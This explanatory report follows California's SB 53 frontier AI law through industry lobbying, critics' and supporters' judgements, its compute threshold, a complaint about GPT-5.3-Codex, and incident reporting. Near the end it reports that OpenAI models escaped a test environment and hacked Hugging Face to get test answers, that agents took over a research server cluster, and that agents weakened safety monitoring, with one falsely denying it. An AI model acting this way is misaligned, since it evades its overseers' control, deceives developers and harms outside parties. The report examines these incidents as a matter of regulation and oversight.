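OpenAI, Meta and Google kept trying to block state AI rules, and by late August they were pressing the White House and Congress to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). In November, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led an attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that they had New York and California in mind. SB 53 took effect on schedule in January 2026.

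### OpenAI and the super PAC

The campaign against state rules also had money to spend on elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. A sister organisation, Build American AI, planned advertisements for federal instead of state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Leading the Future denies wanting to prevent all regulation and says it supports federal rules.

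In June 2026, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* said that the company had given nothing to any super PAC and that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity. Lovely rejected this distinction in a newsletter post on 10 September, which is his fullest statement on OpenAI's lobbying but does not discuss SB 53. He wrote that OpenAI's leadership "wants to kill regulations using any means necessary" and puts layers between itself and the groups that do this to keep OpenAI's staff from objecting.

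He pointed out that Brockman had given $25 million and that Lehane had, according to WIRED, "helped set up" the network. Lehane said he had no part in its daily decisions. But the head of Build American AI had called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter, a description OpenAI disputed. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that one of the network's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say". These facts show that OpenAI's executives have close ties to the network, but not that the company directs it.

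Many employees almost certainly knew about the issue by then, since they had pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May 2026, Transformer reported. One OpenAI researcher, Cerón Uribe, gave at least $428,000 to two super PACs and three candidates, including $14,000 to Wiener's campaign for Congress, according to the Center for Political Accountability (2026). Uribe told WIRED that safety research could be wasted without rules to hold companies accountable. Lovely acknowledged that some employees disliked the lobbying, and thought their scarcity gave them power over the company.

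## How strong the law is, according to Lovely and others

Lovely's only known comment on the strength of SB 53 came on 24 September 2025, when he called it Wiener's "pared down redux of SB 1047" on Bluesky. Newsom had just signalled in New York that he would sign the bill, and Lovely added that he and many others had expected him to sign this one. When Newsom did so five days later, Lovely remarked only that it was exactly a year since the veto of SB 1047.

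EPIC, a privacy group, also called the law a "pared down version" of SB 1047 and noted that it had lost several testing and safety requirements. Lovely is not known to have said whether he thought the law was worth passing despite these cuts.

### What Lovely wanted in 2026

By 2026 Lovely was calling for far more than either bill would have done. He summarised his book in an episode of the Complex Systems podcast, *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. He said that a tiny group of people is trying to make everyone else obsolete, and that the public lets them because it is unaware of the effort, doubts that it will work or thinks nobody can stop it.

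The companies say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually described as a mind that can match a human one. Lovely prefers to think of it as a machine that makes labour. If owners can substitute capital for workers, he expects output to soar and wages to collapse, though he says it "won't be quite that simple". He wants to halt work on AGI until the industry has shown that the technology is safe and won the public's consent. He would keep specialised tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

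For most of the time he was writing the book, Lovely mainly recommended a milder measure. He wanted governments to build a "pause button" to halt AI development if it became too dangerous. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government for something similar, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had also signed the request. But in *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, Lovely called a pause button "a wholly inadequate response" that appealed mainly because nobody could object to it.

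A week later, Lovely wrote an essay for TIME about an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. He reprinted its opening in *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*. He thought the attack showed that AI models are unpredictable and become riskier as they become more capable. He also argued that, even if the models were safe, everyone should have a say in whether companies build machines that could replace all human labour, because such machines would affect everyone irreversibly.

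In September Lovely published an article in The Guardian headlined "We have started losing control of AI. It's time to shut it down", and Vox interviewed him about divisions among people who fear AI. His article "Freeze AI!" followed in The Nation on 25 September and drew lessons from the movement to freeze nuclear weapons. He is giving his share of the book's royalties to Irreplaceable, a group organising a movement against the companies' project, so he now writes as a campaigner as well as a reporter.

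Lovely does not mention disclosure laws in the reprinted opening of the TIME essay or in the newsletter posts about AI policy that he published on 28 July, 2 September and 10 September. He came closest in the second post, *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control*, where he wrote that the industry's voluntary commitments had "failed in many ways". He concluded that nobody can be trusted to build AI designed to replace people, and that companies should not be allowed to try. The failure of those commitments could also be an argument for SB 53, which makes companies keep some of their promises, but Lovely did not make that argument.

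He told Complex Systems that he also favoured regulation by expert agencies. Drawing on a book by Mark MacCarthy, he said the US government had set up such agencies for new industries, including railways, radio and drugs, for almost 150 years. He said software was an exception because it emerged as the country turned to deregulation in the 1970s. SB 53 created no such agency and sends incident reports to an existing emergency office. Still, Lovely's demands do not show what he thinks of SB 53, because someone who wants AGI development stopped could consistently welcome a law that exposes what the developers are doing.

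### How others judged the law

Many of the law's supporters see it as a sound first step. Wiener described it at the signing as a set of commonsense guardrails for understanding and reducing risk. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had criticised SB 1047, told TechCrunch that SB 53 was a victory for reasonable voices. He later became OpenAI's head of strategic futures.

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents the law as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a similar strategy. Legislators who do not yet know which safety measures work can require disclosure first, then write stricter rules based on what they learn. Singer helped write the Working Group report that the law draws on, so was not an impartial judge of it. Nathan Calvin of Encode,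 which sponsored the bill, valued the law partly for its message. He told The New Republic that no American jurisdiction had said so clearly that catastrophic risk from advanced AI was "worth taking seriously".

The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for its limits, arguing that a narrow law leaves room to experiment while giving the state timely information about emerging risks. SB 53 also avoids the objection that SB 1047 relied on unsettled best practices, because it holds each company to its own framework.

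Edwards (2025) was much more critical of the law in *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted*, published in the technology magazine Ars Technica. He pointed out that companies must disclose their safety practices but need not test their models, and that enforcement is weaker than in the vetoed bill. The history of the amendments supports his criticism. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that legislators had weakened all of the law's main provisions to some degree, and the leading developers were already publishing much of what it required.

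Large companies may have found SB 53 easy to comply with, but several of them would have preferred no state law at all. The industry's trade groups opposed the bill to the end, and OpenAI asked for an exemption that would have freed it from most of the new duties.

All these judgements date from around the time the law passed. The supporters' case depends on whether the disclosures cover the most dangerous models and whether the state acts when a company breaks its commitments. The law's first year provides some evidence on both.

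### Models below the threshold

SB 53 counts later refinement of a model towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by moving work from the first stage of training to a later one. The definition does not mention computing used for separate experiments or for running the finished model.

Even so, the threshold seems to miss some of the strongest models. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in capability.

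If Kaplan counted operations the way the law does, these are not frontier models under SB 53, however capable they are. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report when it released such a model, apply its framework to it, or report incidents involving it to the state. The law would also not protect an employee for reporting that such a model could cause a catastrophe, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models.

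Anthropic would still have duties under SB 53 for any model above the threshold. It also publishes system cards by choice, so the public may have lost little information so far. But Anthropic endorsed the law mainly because competition might lead companies to stop disclosing voluntarily, and disclosure is still voluntary for models below the threshold.

The late amendments partly caused the problem. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one of the September changes excluded foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other AI products are built, if they were below the computing threshold. ZwillGen noted that the Legislature anticipated risks from smaller systems and recommended in the law that future safety legislation look beyond computing power.

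Kaplan's statement covers only one company, and other developers may train their models differently. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether they do, because transparency reports don't have to include how much computing power a model used. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are due less than a month after Kaplan's statement.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

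In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, Fortune reported the first prominent accusation that a company had broken it. The Midas Project, the watchdog group whose founder OpenAI had subpoenaed, said OpenAI ignored its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against such a model acting deceptively or sabotaging the company's work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work on its own over long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. The company said it was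 confident it had complied with SB 53.

The dispute is over the law's strongest requirement, that a company follow its own framework. But companies write these frameworks themselves, so if a court accepted OpenAI's reading, other developers would have a reason to keep theirs vague. A ruling against OpenAI would mean they had to write their frameworks more carefully or follow the stricter meaning, though OpenAI could still loosen its own before its next model.

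A court may never rule on the complaint against OpenAI. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, and no lawsuit or fine over the complaint is publicly known. Prosecutors often investigate in private, so this does not mean OpenAI has been cleared. But companies deciding how strictly to read their frameworks have no ruling to worry about so far.

### Whether incidents reach the state

OpenAI had several serious incidents with its AI agents in 2026, and it is not clear that SB 53 required it to report any of them.

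Two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Lovely recounted that they escaped from a supposedly secure environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. They combined several previously unknown flaws in both companies' software. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions in the attack. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development as a result.

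No one is known to have been hurt, and nothing suggests damage on the scale of $1 billion, so the attack could count as a critical safety incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The law's exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply, because OpenAI was testing for hacking. It is less clear whether breaking out of a test environment counts as deception. A lawyer could argue either side, and when a case is unclear, a company has some reason to decide that it doesn't have to report it.

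A second incident might fit the definition better. OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had later taken control of an entire cluster of its research servers. Lovely complained that nobody outside the company knew what this meant "because OpenAI won't tell us", and wrote that OpenAI had not let the external investigators of the Hugging Face attack examine the incident. In October, ABC News reported two more cases in which OpenAI's agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, which looks much more like deceiving the developer.

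OpenAI may have reported some or all of these events to the Office of Emergency Services. Because the reports are confidential, the public cannot tell whether it did, or judge from the published accounts whether the reporting system works. The public has learned about these incidents from OpenAI's own disclosures and outside investigators, not from the state.

In *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, Lovely gave an explanation for OpenAI's relative openness about the Hugging Face attack that is unrelated to SB 53. He suggested that the company might have tried to hide the attack if it had not feared turning its own employees against it. He gave no direct evidence for this belief, and the attack would have been hard to conceal anyway because Hugging Face knew about it. If he is right, pressure from staff made OpenAI more open, which is what a reporting law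 is supposed to do, but that pressure would be weaker at a company whose employees cared less.

### Later laws and proposals

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since followed its general outline and restored some of what California dropped.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, the deadline SB 1047 would have set, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows. Assembly Member Alex Bores, who wrote the act, called Lovely's book "a masterpiece".

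Illinois addressed a larger gap, the lack of independent audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster described Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, two years before those that California removed from SB 53 would have begun. An auditor with access to a company's records could check what the company tested, what it found and whether it followed its framework, which outsiders could not do in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

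Goryachev (2026) reported in *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* that OpenAI asked the state on 22 August to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, along with stronger cybersecurity. The Hugging Face attack had just shown why monitoring at those stages matters. SB 53 already makes large developers assess the risks of using models internally, but it lets them decide how closely to monitor a model during training and testing.

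Nair (2026) reported in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* that OpenAI endorsed four more Californian bills on 9 September. SB 813 provided for independent assessments of AI risk, and AB 1405 set standards for AI auditors. OpenAI was also lobbying for national rules with exemptions for start-ups and open-weight models. Nair suspected a commercial motive and thought the company was using state laws to build a federal system that favoured established firms.

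These endorsements count against Lovely's claim that AI companies support regulation only in the abstract, since the bills were specific and would bring in outsiders to check developers' work. They are weaker evidence than Anthropic's support for SB 53, because OpenAI backed the four bills when they were already on Newsom's desk, while Anthropic backed SB 53 before the Assembly had voted. Lovely published his attack on OpenAI's lobbying the day after its endorsements and did not mention them.
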